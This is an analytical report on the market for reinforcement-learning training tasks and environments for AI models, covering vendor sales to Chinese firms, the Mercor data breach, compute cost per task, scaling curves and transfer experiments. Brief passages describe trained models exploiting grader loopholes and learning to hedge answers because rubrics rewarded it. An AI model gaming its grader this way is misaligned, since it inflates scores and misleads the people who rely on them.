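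In November, an investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine American vendors to work for Chinese AI companies. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk had seen data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. The evidence on the other eight varied, and some may have supplied other kinds of data. Kourabi and Patel had written in January that they believed Surge sold environments to the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. They also believed that these environments played a huge part in improving the models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they gave no comparison with and without the purchases.

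Chinese buyers often choose ready-made sets of tasks. A vendor may develop its methods on a custom project for an American company, then use them to make a standard package for several buyers. Buying the package can save a Chinese company months of testing which tasks and grading rules work. Tencent was looking for something more specific in August, when it brought a list of data it wanted on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves to a conference in Seoul.

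Some American politicians and commentators want to stop the trade with China. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, argues that vendors should have to choose between US government contracts and Chinese customers with military links (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). Surge has listed the US Army and Air Force among its customers, and Mercor told its staff in July that it had won a federal contract. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the government could use existing law to block the sales. ChinaTalk raised concerns about environments for cybersecurity or biology, but did not establish that anyone had sold them to China.

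The founders of Scale AI and Micro1, two competing data vendors, have also criticised Mercor for its Chinese sales, according to Kulikova (Куликова) in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive denied that the company was helping customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both critics would gain if Mercor lost customers, but Scale gave up a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds.

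Sean Cai, a data consultant, defended the trade to Forbes, arguing that export limits would harm American open-source developers because only the two or three richest AI companies could afford to build their own expert networks. The argument assumes that vendors need Chinese revenue to stay in business. Mercor gets 2% of its revenue from China and could manage without it, though AfterQuery might struggle. Mercor still plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win more Chinese customers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

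A ban would also help China's own vendors. Huxiu reports that one of them, UniPat, was in talks in September to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, when it was less than a year old. Kourabi and Patel say Chinese investors want domestic suppliers that can undercut American prices. A ban could slow Chinese developers while those suppliers improve, but the developers would probably end up buying much of the same work from them.

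### The Mercor breach

On 30 March 2026, a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the data allegedly included applicants' personal details, video interviews with experts, source code and company secrets. The reported asking price was $1 million, and the buyer would not get exclusive rights.

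Kannegieter points out that Mercor was paying its contractors more than that every day. If the files held training data from many projects, a buyer could have paid a tiny fraction of what the data cost to make. But it is unclear how much of the stolen material was training data, and an asking price for stolen files is a poor measure of their value. A legitimate AI company would also take a serious legal risk by using them.

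Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared that the breach had exposed how it develops its models. One vendor can hold tasks, rubrics and instructions from several competing AI companies, so a single break-in may reveal what all of them are working on. A company that has paid four or five times the normal price for exclusive tasks loses that exclusivity if the tasks leak. If it was keeping some of them as a private test, it can no longer be sure that other models haven't been trained on them.

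### Buying the records of real companies

An AI developer can buy the records of a real company instead of paying experts to invent one. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups for their private code. If so, the price may depend on how many tasks the code can yield. An archive that yielded 400 tasks worth $200 each would be worth $80,000, before subtracting the costs of setting up the software and checking the legal rights. One that yielded 2,000 such tasks would be worth $400,000. But $200 is a generous value for a task that software can generate for a few cents, even if the code is new to the models.

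Companies still in business can sell their records too. Huxiu describes the founder of an AI application that had collected a large amount of user activity data. The founder asked a friend at DeepSeek where models were heading, and the friend suggested giving up the product and selling the data. The application was already profitable, but the prices on offer were still tempting.

Such records contain real mistakes, interruptions and corrections that experts might not think to invent. They also contain information about customers and employees who never agreed to its use in training an AI model. Removing names may not be enough, because other details in a contract or a chain of emails can identify a client.

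The buyer also has to make sure the seller obtained the records legally. Huxiu's second article describes vendors that steal data or keep copies of information passing through their software, and others that name experts who took no real part in the work. A careful buyer would ask for evidence of ownership and consent, and for a way to trace each task to the person or company that produced it.

### Is selling environments a good business?

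The column in The Information argues that these start-ups seem to have no lasting protection against competitors. Their customers are few, large and well informed. AI companies can switch suppliers, copy a successful approach or do the work themselves, and Anthropic seems to be deliberately encouraging competition.

Mercor's accounts support part of this argument. About 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of AI models, so losing one large customer could do serious damage. Mercor also pays contractors about $67 of every $100 it receives, which leaves it $33. If customers negotiated a 10% discount and contractors' pay stayed the same, it would keep only $23, and its gross profit would fall by 30%. It could pass some of the cut on to contractors, but the better ones might leave.

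Smaller start-ups are even more exposed, because they have only one to three customers each and a cancelled contract can remove most of their income. A website clone that customers buy once and reuse for years also brings in no more money unless the start-up keeps writing tasks for it.

Vendors can reply that customers have to keep buying, because the old tasks become too easy for each new model. Managing thousands of experts is also difficult, which gives firms that do it well some protection from competitors. Demand seems strong too, since one founder interviewed by Barber and Denain could have sold more good tasks than the company could make. *Feeding the machine* reported in 2025 that data vendors were among the few AI companies making a profit.

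Investors have mostly backed the vendors. AfterQuery's reported valuation rose from $300 million in April 2026 to $3.2 billion in September, and Mercor was reportedly in talks at a valuation of around $20 billion. These valuations depend on continued growth, and we can infer little from them about the dozens of smaller firms.

A vendor earns better margins by selling the same set of tasks to several customers, because it pays the experts only once. Suppose a set of 500 tasks costs $500,000 to make and sells for $750,000. One sale earns a profit of $250,000, while three earn $1.75 million. But each additional sale makes the tasks less valuable to a customer that wants an advantage over its competitors, and customers that care enough about that advantage will pay for exclusive rights or build their own tasks.

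## How much computing does each task use, and what price does that justify?

An AI company pays for a task and also for the computing used whenever a model practises on it. Estimates of the computing cost for one hard software task range from about $10 to several thousand dollars. The higher the true cost, the more sense it makes to pay for a good task, because a bad one wastes the computing as well.

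### The formula

The computing cost of a task is:

attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token × number of times the company uses the task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, put numbers to this for their start-up, Mechanize. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

That is the cost of one training run, but they also assumed that a company uses each task five times, in research as well as in training the final model, which brings the total to $2,400. They argued that it would then make little sense to spend only $100 on the task itself. Mechanize builds expensive tasks by hand and so gains if buyers accept this argument, but anyone can put other numbers into the formula.

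### Testing the inputs

Erdil and colleagues attributed the 64 attempts to the training of R1, but DeepSeek reported 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero and used 64 in its earlier mathematics work. Still, 64 is reasonable for hard tasks, since the people Barber and Denain interviewed spoke of 64 or 128. The same task may also come up more than once in a training run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 48,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at a time. Each problem came up about twice in 200 steps, so it got about 34 attempts in total.

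In Mechanize's experience, advanced tasks took about 100,000 tokens per attempt in August 2025, compared with 20,000 for the older SWE-bench Verified. Lengths seemed to be growing fivefold a year, so Erdil and colleagues forecast that attempts would soon take half a million tokens. By July 2026, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) was describing attempts as often hundreds of thousands of tokens long, so the forecast looks about right for long tasks. Office tasks can be shorter; the longest attempts in Mercor's 2026 training runs had about 128,000 tokens.

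The $15 was the public price of a million output tokens from xAI's Grok 4. A company's own cost is lower, because the public price includes a profit margin. Many of the tokens in a long attempt are also cheaper than output tokens, because they are files and tool results that the model only reads. But the formula leaves out the cost of updating the model afterwards and of running the sandboxes and judging models.

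The public price is still the right one to use if the company is short of chips and could sell the same computing to customers, because every token it uses for training is then one it can't sell. The price is too high if the chips would otherwise be idle, or if the company could sell more tokens only by charging less for them.

The number of uses is the hardest input to check. A company can reuse a task to train later models, but the task may be too easy for a better model to learn from.

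| Case | Attempts | Tokens per attempt | Price per million tokens | Uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's estimate | 64 | 500,000 | $15 | 5 | $2,400 |
| Fewer attempts, as for R1-Zero | 16 | 500,000 | $15 | 5 | $600 |
| Longest attempts in Mercor's 2026 runs | 64 | 128,000 | $15 | 5 | $614 |
| Attempts twice as long | 64 | 1,000,000 | $15 | 5 | $4,800 |
| Own cost a third of the public price | 64 | 500,000 | $5 | 5 | $800 |
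| Only one use | 64 | 500,000 | $15 | 1 | $480 |
| Low values throughout | 16 | 128,000 | $5 | 1 | $10 |
| High values throughout | 128 | 1,000,000 | $15 | 5 | $9,600 |

The inputs multiply, so modest disagreements about each one produce totals that differ almost a thousandfold.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimated that a hard software task uses $10 to $1,000 of computing, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. Redwood is a safety organisation and doesn't sell tasks. Mechanize's figures of 64 attempts per use and five uses give 320 attempts, well within Redwood's range. The two estimates differ only in the cost of an attempt, which Mechanize puts at $7.50. At Grok 4's public price, Redwood's upper figure of $1 would buy about 67,000 tokens, which seems low for the longest software tasks but plausible for a mixture of long and short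 ones.

One reader commented on Redwood Research's blog that the estimate was 10 to 100 times too low, because they expected about 100 training steps with 100 attempts in each, or 10,000 attempts. But a step normally covers many tasks, so most of those attempts would be at other tasks. Two arguments in the same discussion support a figure lower than Mechanize's, namely that companies also train on many smaller tasks and that public prices may be three times what the computing costs them.

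*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one attempt by a small model, with 8 billion parameters, costs about 2 cents. At that price, 64 attempts cost $1.28.

### Do expensive runs need expensive tasks?

Erdil and colleagues describe tasks and computing as complements, meaning that the more a company spends on one, the more it gains from spending on the other. Suppose a company can buy a careful task for $1,000 or a rough one for $100, and either will use $2,400 of computing. The careful task costs ten times as much to buy, but with computing included it costs only 36% more ($3,400 compared with $2,500), so it is the better purchase if the model learns at least 36% more from it.

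With $10 of computing per task, the full cost is $1,010 for the careful task and $110 for the cheaper one, so the model would have to learn more than nine times as much from the careful task to justify the extra cost. The argument for careful tasks is therefore much stronger for a leading company whose models make long attempts than for a university training a small model.

It also depends on a higher price buying a better task, which it doesn't always do. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with planted bugs, a small model learned about as much from bugs that cost nothing as from bugs that cost 5.5 cents each. Redwood Research also points out that people often build environments in batches, so a design can take a lot of expensive skilled labour but yield many similar tasks, each of which may be cheap.

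A company can also avoid wasting $2,400 on a bad task by testing it first. At Mechanize's prices, 16 trial attempts cost $120 and will identify most tasks that the model always passes or always fails. They are less likely to reveal a grader loophole that the model hasn't found yet, so the seller's careful work is worth most in preventing those loopholes.

Many cheap tasks are a better choice than a few expensive ones when attempts are short, when a program can reliably generate and check the tasks, or when training benefits more from variety than from polish. Quality can matter even among cheap tasks. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that 85 environments and 2,575 tasks produced better results on a test of tool use than competing methods got from far larger collections. Software built those environments, so the result is evidence for careful checking, not for paying thousands of dollars per task.

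Even if the complements argument is right, it doesn't determine how much to spend on tasks for each dollar of computing. Erdil and colleagues expect spending on the two to grow in proportion, but the ratio could be one to ten or one to one. Redwood suggests only that spending the same order of magnitude on both could be reasonable.

### Did task prices rise as Mechanize predicted?

In August 2025 Erdil and colleagues predicted that, within about a year, AI companies would pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their flagship models. They thought spending much less than $500 per task was already inefficient.

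Five months into that year, only the top of Barber and Denain's usual range of $200 to $2,000 was close to the prediction. No later public price for American tasks shows a jump, and the Chinese prices reported in November were below the prediction too. A few thousand dollars is believable for a task sold with exclusive rights, but on the public evidence, the prediction has not come true for what companies typically pay.

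Attempts got longer over the same period, roughly as Mechanize expected. If computing per task grew several times over while task prices stayed the same, prices did not rise in proportion to computing. One likely reason is that a company can order more chips far more easily than it can find, train and supervise thousands more good task writers.

### One score after a million tokens

Reinforcement learning uses so much computing partly because the model gets very little feedback for it. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculated the amount in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the university's AI governance group, Oxford AIGI. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

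In pre-training, the model learns from every token. There are 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens, so each can carry up to about 16 bits of information early in training. Later, when the model can guess most tokens from the context, each carries about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, an attempt that the grader marks as pass or fail carries at most one bit, however long it is. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001 for one of a million.

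Most attempts carry less than one bit, because a result that everyone expected is hardly informative. If the pass rate is p, the average information in a result is:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass/fail result gives an average of 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, but only 0.14 bits at 2%. If each attempt costs $7.50, a bit costs $7.50 at the 50% pass rate and about $53 at the 2% rate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stresses that pre-training must first bring the model to a reasonable pass rate. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* discusses his argument alongside Ord's.

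Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits, that a model may not absorb everything available to it in either kind of training, and that partial credit can add information. A rubric with four equally weighted criteria has five possible scores, which carry at most 2.3 bits, still very little for 100,000 tokens.

Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website helps a model much less than knowing whether its repair worked. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that pre-training provides a lot of information but most of it is irrelevant to any particular job, whereas a score in reinforcement learning measures success at the job itself. That could explain why models often improve within a few hundred steps, and why imitating their own successful attempts tends to work less well, even though it gives them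 something to learn at every token.

The essay is explicitly speculative, but the training of R1-Zero supports its main point. The model's 5.3 million attempts could provide at most 5.3 million bits of information, or about two thirds of a megabyte, roughly the size of a novel in plain text. Yet its average AIME score rose fivefold. A little information can change a model a lot if the model has already learned most of what it needs in pre-training.

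The shortage of information makes reinforcement learning a poor way to teach a model something from scratch, though it can still be worth the money. According to the essay, developers therefore often train a model first on text resembling the target work, so that fewer attempts are wasted.

### How returns flatten

The most detailed public study of what more computing buys is Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The researchers, many of them working at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour on one graphics processor. They trained models on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for testing, and found that the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

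R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount of computing C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing needed to get halfway there, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for their best method, which gives these returns:

| Computing, as a multiple of the halfway amount | Share of the possible gain |
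|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98% |

The last doubling uses as much computing as all the training before it and adds about 4% of the possible gain. A company that can fit the curve early can stop before then. In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted how it would continue over the next 50,000.

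Some changes raised the ceiling itself. In one comparison, calculating the model's output probabilities with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Dropping problems once the model passed them at least 90% of the time also raised it. Allowing longer attempts, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computing that the smaller model used. A company that stops seeing gains may therefore need a different method or model before it needs more tasks.

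These curves describe one fixed set of problems, and the test problems came from the same collection. Cheng, Huang and colleagues checked predictions on other kinds of work. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training. One was the S-shaped curve, and the other was a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of computing adds the same number of points. They then continued training to step 350, almost doubling the computing.

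The model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened out. Both curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. Meta has reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model. Even on a straight line, each equal improvement needs twice as much additional computing as the one before, so costs rise rapidly.

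Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* is more pessimistic. It estimates from OpenAI's published charts that a company has to increase training 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computing when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that this estimate is based on little data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

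### More attempts, more tasks or more environments?

When the curve flattens, a company can give the model more attempts at its existing tasks or buy new ones. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied the first option, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. As the computing budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. With 6,000 fairly easy mathematics problems, 512 attempts at a time worked best at the largest budgets. With only 500 problems, the best number was 256, and 512 made results worse. The model was overfitting, or learning the particular problems instead of something more general.

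Having few tasks therefore limits how much computing a company can use well, but the limit can be high. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) kept the total amount of training constant while reducing the number of distinct mathematics problems. It found no significant drop in performance when the model went through each problem up to 25 times, but clear overfitting at 100.

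At Mechanize's $480 a pass, 25 passes over a task cost $12,000, so a company that reuses its tasks this much has more reason to pay for good ones. But it also needs only a twenty-fifth as many tasks as it would if it used each one once.

He and colleagues varied the numbers of environments, distinct tasks and attempts separately, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. They measured failure as minus the logarithm of the success rate, and worked out how fast the avoidable part of it shrank. For their 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, doubling each quantity had these effects:

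| What doubles | Fitted exponent | Reduction in avoidable failure |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Distinct tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and type of work tested. At the largest budget, a model reached 51.3% when the money was divided according to these results, and 42.9% when nearly all of it was spent on attempts. At small budgets, the division made little difference.

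This doesn't contradict the finding that the number of attempts should rise with the budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues compared more attempts with longer training on the same problems, while He and colleagues also considered adding new material. The finding on reuse is harder to reconcile with the benefit of new tasks, but He and colleagues started with about 10,000 tasks, and doubling the number of tasks from there changed the success rate by less than two points. A company with a few hundred tasks probably has more to gain from new ones.

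Adding environments also brings diminishing returns. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of environments from zero to about 2,000, and the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came with the first 500. Each new environment probably brought its own tasks, so the result doesn't separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more tasks.

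In He and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit of new environments came from switching to a different code project, app or website. Rearranging the tools in an existing environment helped about as much as adding tasks, but generating an environment cost $4.10 and generating a task cost 18 cents, so adding tasks was better value. Changing only an environment's starting content helped very little.

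They estimate that a new project, app or website is the best purchase if it costs less than about $40. Nebius's automated search of public code looks well within that limit, at about 6 cents per finished task for model calls, while a $20,000 website clone is far above it. But the limit depends on what everything else costs. If a leading company pays $7.50 for an attempt instead of 2 cents, and its other costs are higher in the same proportion, the limit rises to about $15,000, not far below the clone's price.

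## How much better does a model get, and does the gain carry over?

After training on one or two thousand expert-written tasks, open models have gained about 11 percentage points on new tasks of the same kind. Less of the gain carries over to different work, and almost none to tests of general knowledge. Most of the evidence about office work comes from firms that sell the tasks.

### Three experiments with professional tasks

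In 2026 Mercor published three experiments in which it and its partners trained open models, whose weights anyone can download, on Mercor's tasks in banking, consulting and law. Each time, they tested the models on the original 480-task version of APEX-Agents.

| Experiment | Model | Training tasks | Result on APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GLM 4.6 | 874 | Pass@1 nearly doubled from 3.8% |
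| February | GLM-4.7 | Almost 2,000 | Pass@1 reached 26.6% in corporate law |
| September | Qwen3.5-397B | 1,928 | Pass@1 rose from 16.11% to 27.29% |

*Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes the January experiment, in which Applied Compute, a company that builds custom AI agents for businesses, trained the model with a single pass through the tasks. The score in corporate law tripled, and progress during training was close to a straight line, which suggested that more tasks would help. The overall score roughly doubled, but it started so low that the gain was less than four points. The model went from completing about 18 of the 480 tasks to completing fewer than 37.

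In one legal task, the model had to judge whether a company's payments to shareholders complied with American tax law. Before training, it read the payment schedule and tax returns, assumed that the payments matched each shareholder's stake, and wrote a professional-looking memo that wrongly found the company in substantial compliance. After training, it read the relevant sections of the tax code, wrote short programs to check the payments, and found that one shareholder had been overpaid in two separate years.

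The February model, called Applied Compute: Small, took first place in corporate law on Mercor's leaderboard. Across all three professions it came fourth by mean score, the average share of rubric criteria met, while GLM-4.7 was 17th. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents*, compared how the two models worked:

| Behaviour | GLM-4.7 | After training |
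|---|---|---|
| Average steps per attempt | 72 | 43 |
| Attempts in which the model ran code | 19% | 98% |
| Average length of the final answer | 631 tokens | 1,956 tokens |

Before training, GLM-4.7 often repeated broken commands or kept working without making progress. The trained model found the right files sooner, but it read so much of them that it used about 2 million tokens per attempt, four times as many as before. At the lowest price Mercor found for GLM-4.7, $0.50 per million input tokens, an attempt would cost about $1 instead of 25 cents.

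In September, Mercor and the SkyRL team trained the largest model of the three. It gained 11 points, or about 54 more tasks completed out of 480. A much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, improved by a similar amount and overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The small model gained most in corporate law and the large one in management consulting, although both trained on the same tasks.

The September team also tried several changes to the training method on the small model. The best one, which added 3.9 points, gave every task equal weight in an update. The usual method gives every token equal weight, so the tasks with the longest attempts dominate. Training as a whole added 10 to 12 points, so Mercor concluded that the algorithm mattered less than the data.

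The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the team varied the algorithm but not the tasks, and the total gain depends on the algorithm and the computing as well as the data. Measuring the value of Mercor's tasks would require training the same model with the same method on fewer or cheaper tasks. There is better evidence that the choice among standard algorithms matters little. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them on mathematics problems and found only small differences.

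### How much of the gain is professional skill?

Mercor made both the training tasks and the test, and says they have the same shape. The test uses new companies and questions, but its file types, tools and style of rubric are familiar from training. A model can therefore score higher by learning more law or by learning how this kind of task works. The February figures suggest that tool habits account for a good part of the gain, since a model that hardly ever ran code began running it in nearly every attempt. Such habits are useful in a real office too, but a law firm can't take the score as a measure of legal knowledge.

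Some of the gain may also come from hedging, which the original test rewarded. If the training rubrics rewarded it too, the model could have learned to hedge. Foody and colleagues argued in February that their model's answers weren't long enough to suggest it was including everything it found. Answer length is weak evidence, though, because a model can hedge in a few words. Some older models lost more than 20% of their Pass@1 score under the stricter judge that Bennett and colleagues introduced, even when explicitly warned not to hedge. Mercor has published the weights of its September models, so anyone could test this by running them under the new judge.

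Another problem with the February comparison is that the two models used different harnesses. Mercor says GLM-4.7 had the richer one, which often improves scores, so the comparison may understate the effect of training. But harness changes can have large effects in either direction. Mercor found that repairing its tools added six points to a model's mean score without any training.

The three experiments also can't be combined into one curve of score against number of tasks, because each started from a different model. The September model scored 16% before it was trained on any of the tasks.

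### Results from other developers

Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor, got a gain of almost the same size in a different kind of work. Its environment, CoreCraft, simulates customer support at an online computer-parts shop and contains more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. On 150 tasks kept out of training, the pass rate rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, above Claude Opus 4.5's 33.49% and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

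With only 150 test tasks, each of those scores is uncertain by about 7 points either way, though the comparison between the two versions of the model is more precise because both were tested on the same tasks. Mercor's January experiment used the same model and nearly as many tasks, but the score rose by less than 4 points, on a test where the model started much lower. So the number of tasks alone is a poor guide to how much a buyer's model will improve.

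Developers that don't sell tasks have also reported large gains within a single environment. A team mainly from Fudan University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately in five simple environments (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*). In an imitation web shop, the score rose from 28.59% to 86.50%. Training only on the shop's easier tasks still raised the score on the harder ones by 60 points, so the model had learned much more than the answers to particular tasks.

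Gains are smaller when the model is already good at the work. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports improvements of 5.8 to 9.4 points on SWE-bench Verified for a 35-billion-parameter model that started at around 60%.

### Comparison with the leading general models

The trained Qwen model's 27.29% would have led the APEX-Agents leaderboard in January 2026, when the best score was 24%. By September it was far behind Claude Fable 5.1, which led the revised test, APEX-Agents 1.1, with 68.6%. A later leaderboard on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1%.

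The models' scores of 27% and 68.6% can't be compared directly because they come from different versions of the test. The revised version has clearer tasks and better tools, which raise scores, but also a stricter judge, which lowers the scores of models that hedge. Bennett and colleagues say that scores rose overall, but there is no way to convert a score from one version to the other.

The models at the top of the leaderboard also aren't reliable examples of what a model can do without bought tasks, because they may well have been trained on tasks like those in Mercor's experiments. Barber and Denain report that vendors sell some tasks to several AI companies at once, and Mercor advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 fields. The companies that make the leading models don't publish lists of what they bought.

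High scores on well-known tests can also exaggerate how well models handle fresh tasks. Mercor has added its own tasks to several public tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 83.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 47.5% on Mercor's extended version. Claude Fable 5 scores 95.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 78.7% on the extended version. The new tasks may be harder, or the models may have had too much practice on tasks resembling the old ones. Mercor's figures don't separate these explanations, and the company profits if customers decide they need new tests. Claude Opus 5, however, scores higher on the extended version of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic questions, than on the original.

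These scores weaken the case for a company to train an open model on professional tasks for its own use. The main argument for doing so is the lower price. In February, Mercor put the price of input tokens on long tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 at 20 times that of GLM-4.7. An attempt that used 2 million input tokens would cost about $20 with Opus and $1 with the trained model. A company with thousands of similar tasks and a way to check the results might accept a lower success rate at that price.

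### Does the gain survive a change of harness?

A company may train a model in one harness and use it in another, with different commands and instructions. *LEGO-RL* gives an example in which the gain disappeared. The coding model KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev is a further-trained version of Qwen3.6-35B. It scored 3.4 points higher than the original model in Claude Code, the harness for which its developers report results, but 0.4 points lower in another harness, OpenHands SDK.

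Mercor's September models did better. Mercor trained them with special commands for documents, mail and other applications, then moved them to OpenCode, which lacks those commands and requires models to work through code and files. The models kept most of their improvement, and the smaller model kept more of it than the larger one. Mercor plausibly attributes this difference to the smaller model having come to rely on running code during training, while the larger one still preferred the special commands.

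Training in several harnesses seems to help. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that it improved results in harnesses the model had never used, but that the benefit depended on how developers chose the variations. Mixing a few existing harnesses may not be enough. *Harness-S* (2026) trained a small model to master tasks it had solved only in modified versions of the harness. This produced better results in Claude Code and OpenClaw than training on a fixed mixture did, though the model still scored lower there than in the harness used for training.

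Some developers now plan for this. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a set of very simple harnesses whose instructions, tools and ways of managing long texts can be recombined freely. Its developers avoided commercial harnesses because their parts depend on each other too much to vary one at a time. A buyer who will use only one harness can simply train in that one.

### Does it carry over to other kinds of work?

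Mercor also tested its September models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in yet another harness. The benchmark's command-line tasks are very different from reading contracts and valuing companies, but Mercor reports that the improvement carried over, again more strongly for the smaller model. Both kinds of work depend on running code, so habits learned on office tasks could help directly.

Surge gives more detailed figures for its customer-support model:

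| Test | What it contains | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, unseen tasks | Support for a computer-parts shop | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for another shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 108 long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel | Using several software functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |

The model gained nearly 7 points on Toolathlon, over half of its gain on CoreCraft. This is the most interesting result, since Toolathlon's tasks include managing servers and marking students' assignments. Mehta and colleagues credit their environment's realism and expert-written rubrics, but they didn't train a comparison model on simpler or cheaper tasks.

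Another result casts doubt on their explanation. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a model on about 2,000 tasks in generated environments, each with its own database and set of tools. The model gained 9.8 points on a retail customer-service test from the same τ²-Bench family and 7.8 on MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use. The starting model was different from Surge's, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but they show that a model can get a similar benefit from environments that experts didn't build by hand.

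Xi and colleagues found much less carry-over. They tested each trained model in the four environments it hadn't practised in:

| Trained in | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 points | +4.8 points |
| SearchQA (questions answered by search) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld (household tasks in text) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
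| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environments where it trained and 3.4 in others. The ratio looks worse than Surge's partly because these environments have peculiar rules. A model gains a lot by learning which commands a household simulator accepts, but that knowledge doesn't help it in a simulated shop. The researchers also used much smaller models than Surge did.

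Training helped more when the tasks were related. Training on search questions raised the web-shop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box. Training in BabyAI cut the same score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and the model came to depend on that list, which the shop doesn't provide. Training with too much help of this kind can therefore make a model worse at real work.

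Training in several environments is a good way to broaden narrow gains. Xi and colleagues found that models did about equally well whether they learned the environments one after another or all mixed together. When a model trained first on the shop and then on TextCraft, its shop score barely changed, from 86.5% to 86.3%. A company can therefore usually add a field later without repeating the earlier training.

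### General knowledge, mathematics and other professions

Scores on tests of academic knowledge hardly changed in any of these experiments. Mercor used Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In February the trained model scored 1.3 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.4 higher on GPQA, and neither difference was statistically significant. The September models showed no significant change either. The *Rufus-Air* model held steady or improved slightly on tests of mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. The training did no obvious harm, but practice at office work doesn't seem to improve a model's knowledge of science.

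Gains may carry over just as poorly between mathematics and other abilities. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. Evidence on whether training in tool use improves mathematics is consistent with this. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 mathematics problems, the model solved 84 both before and after this training.

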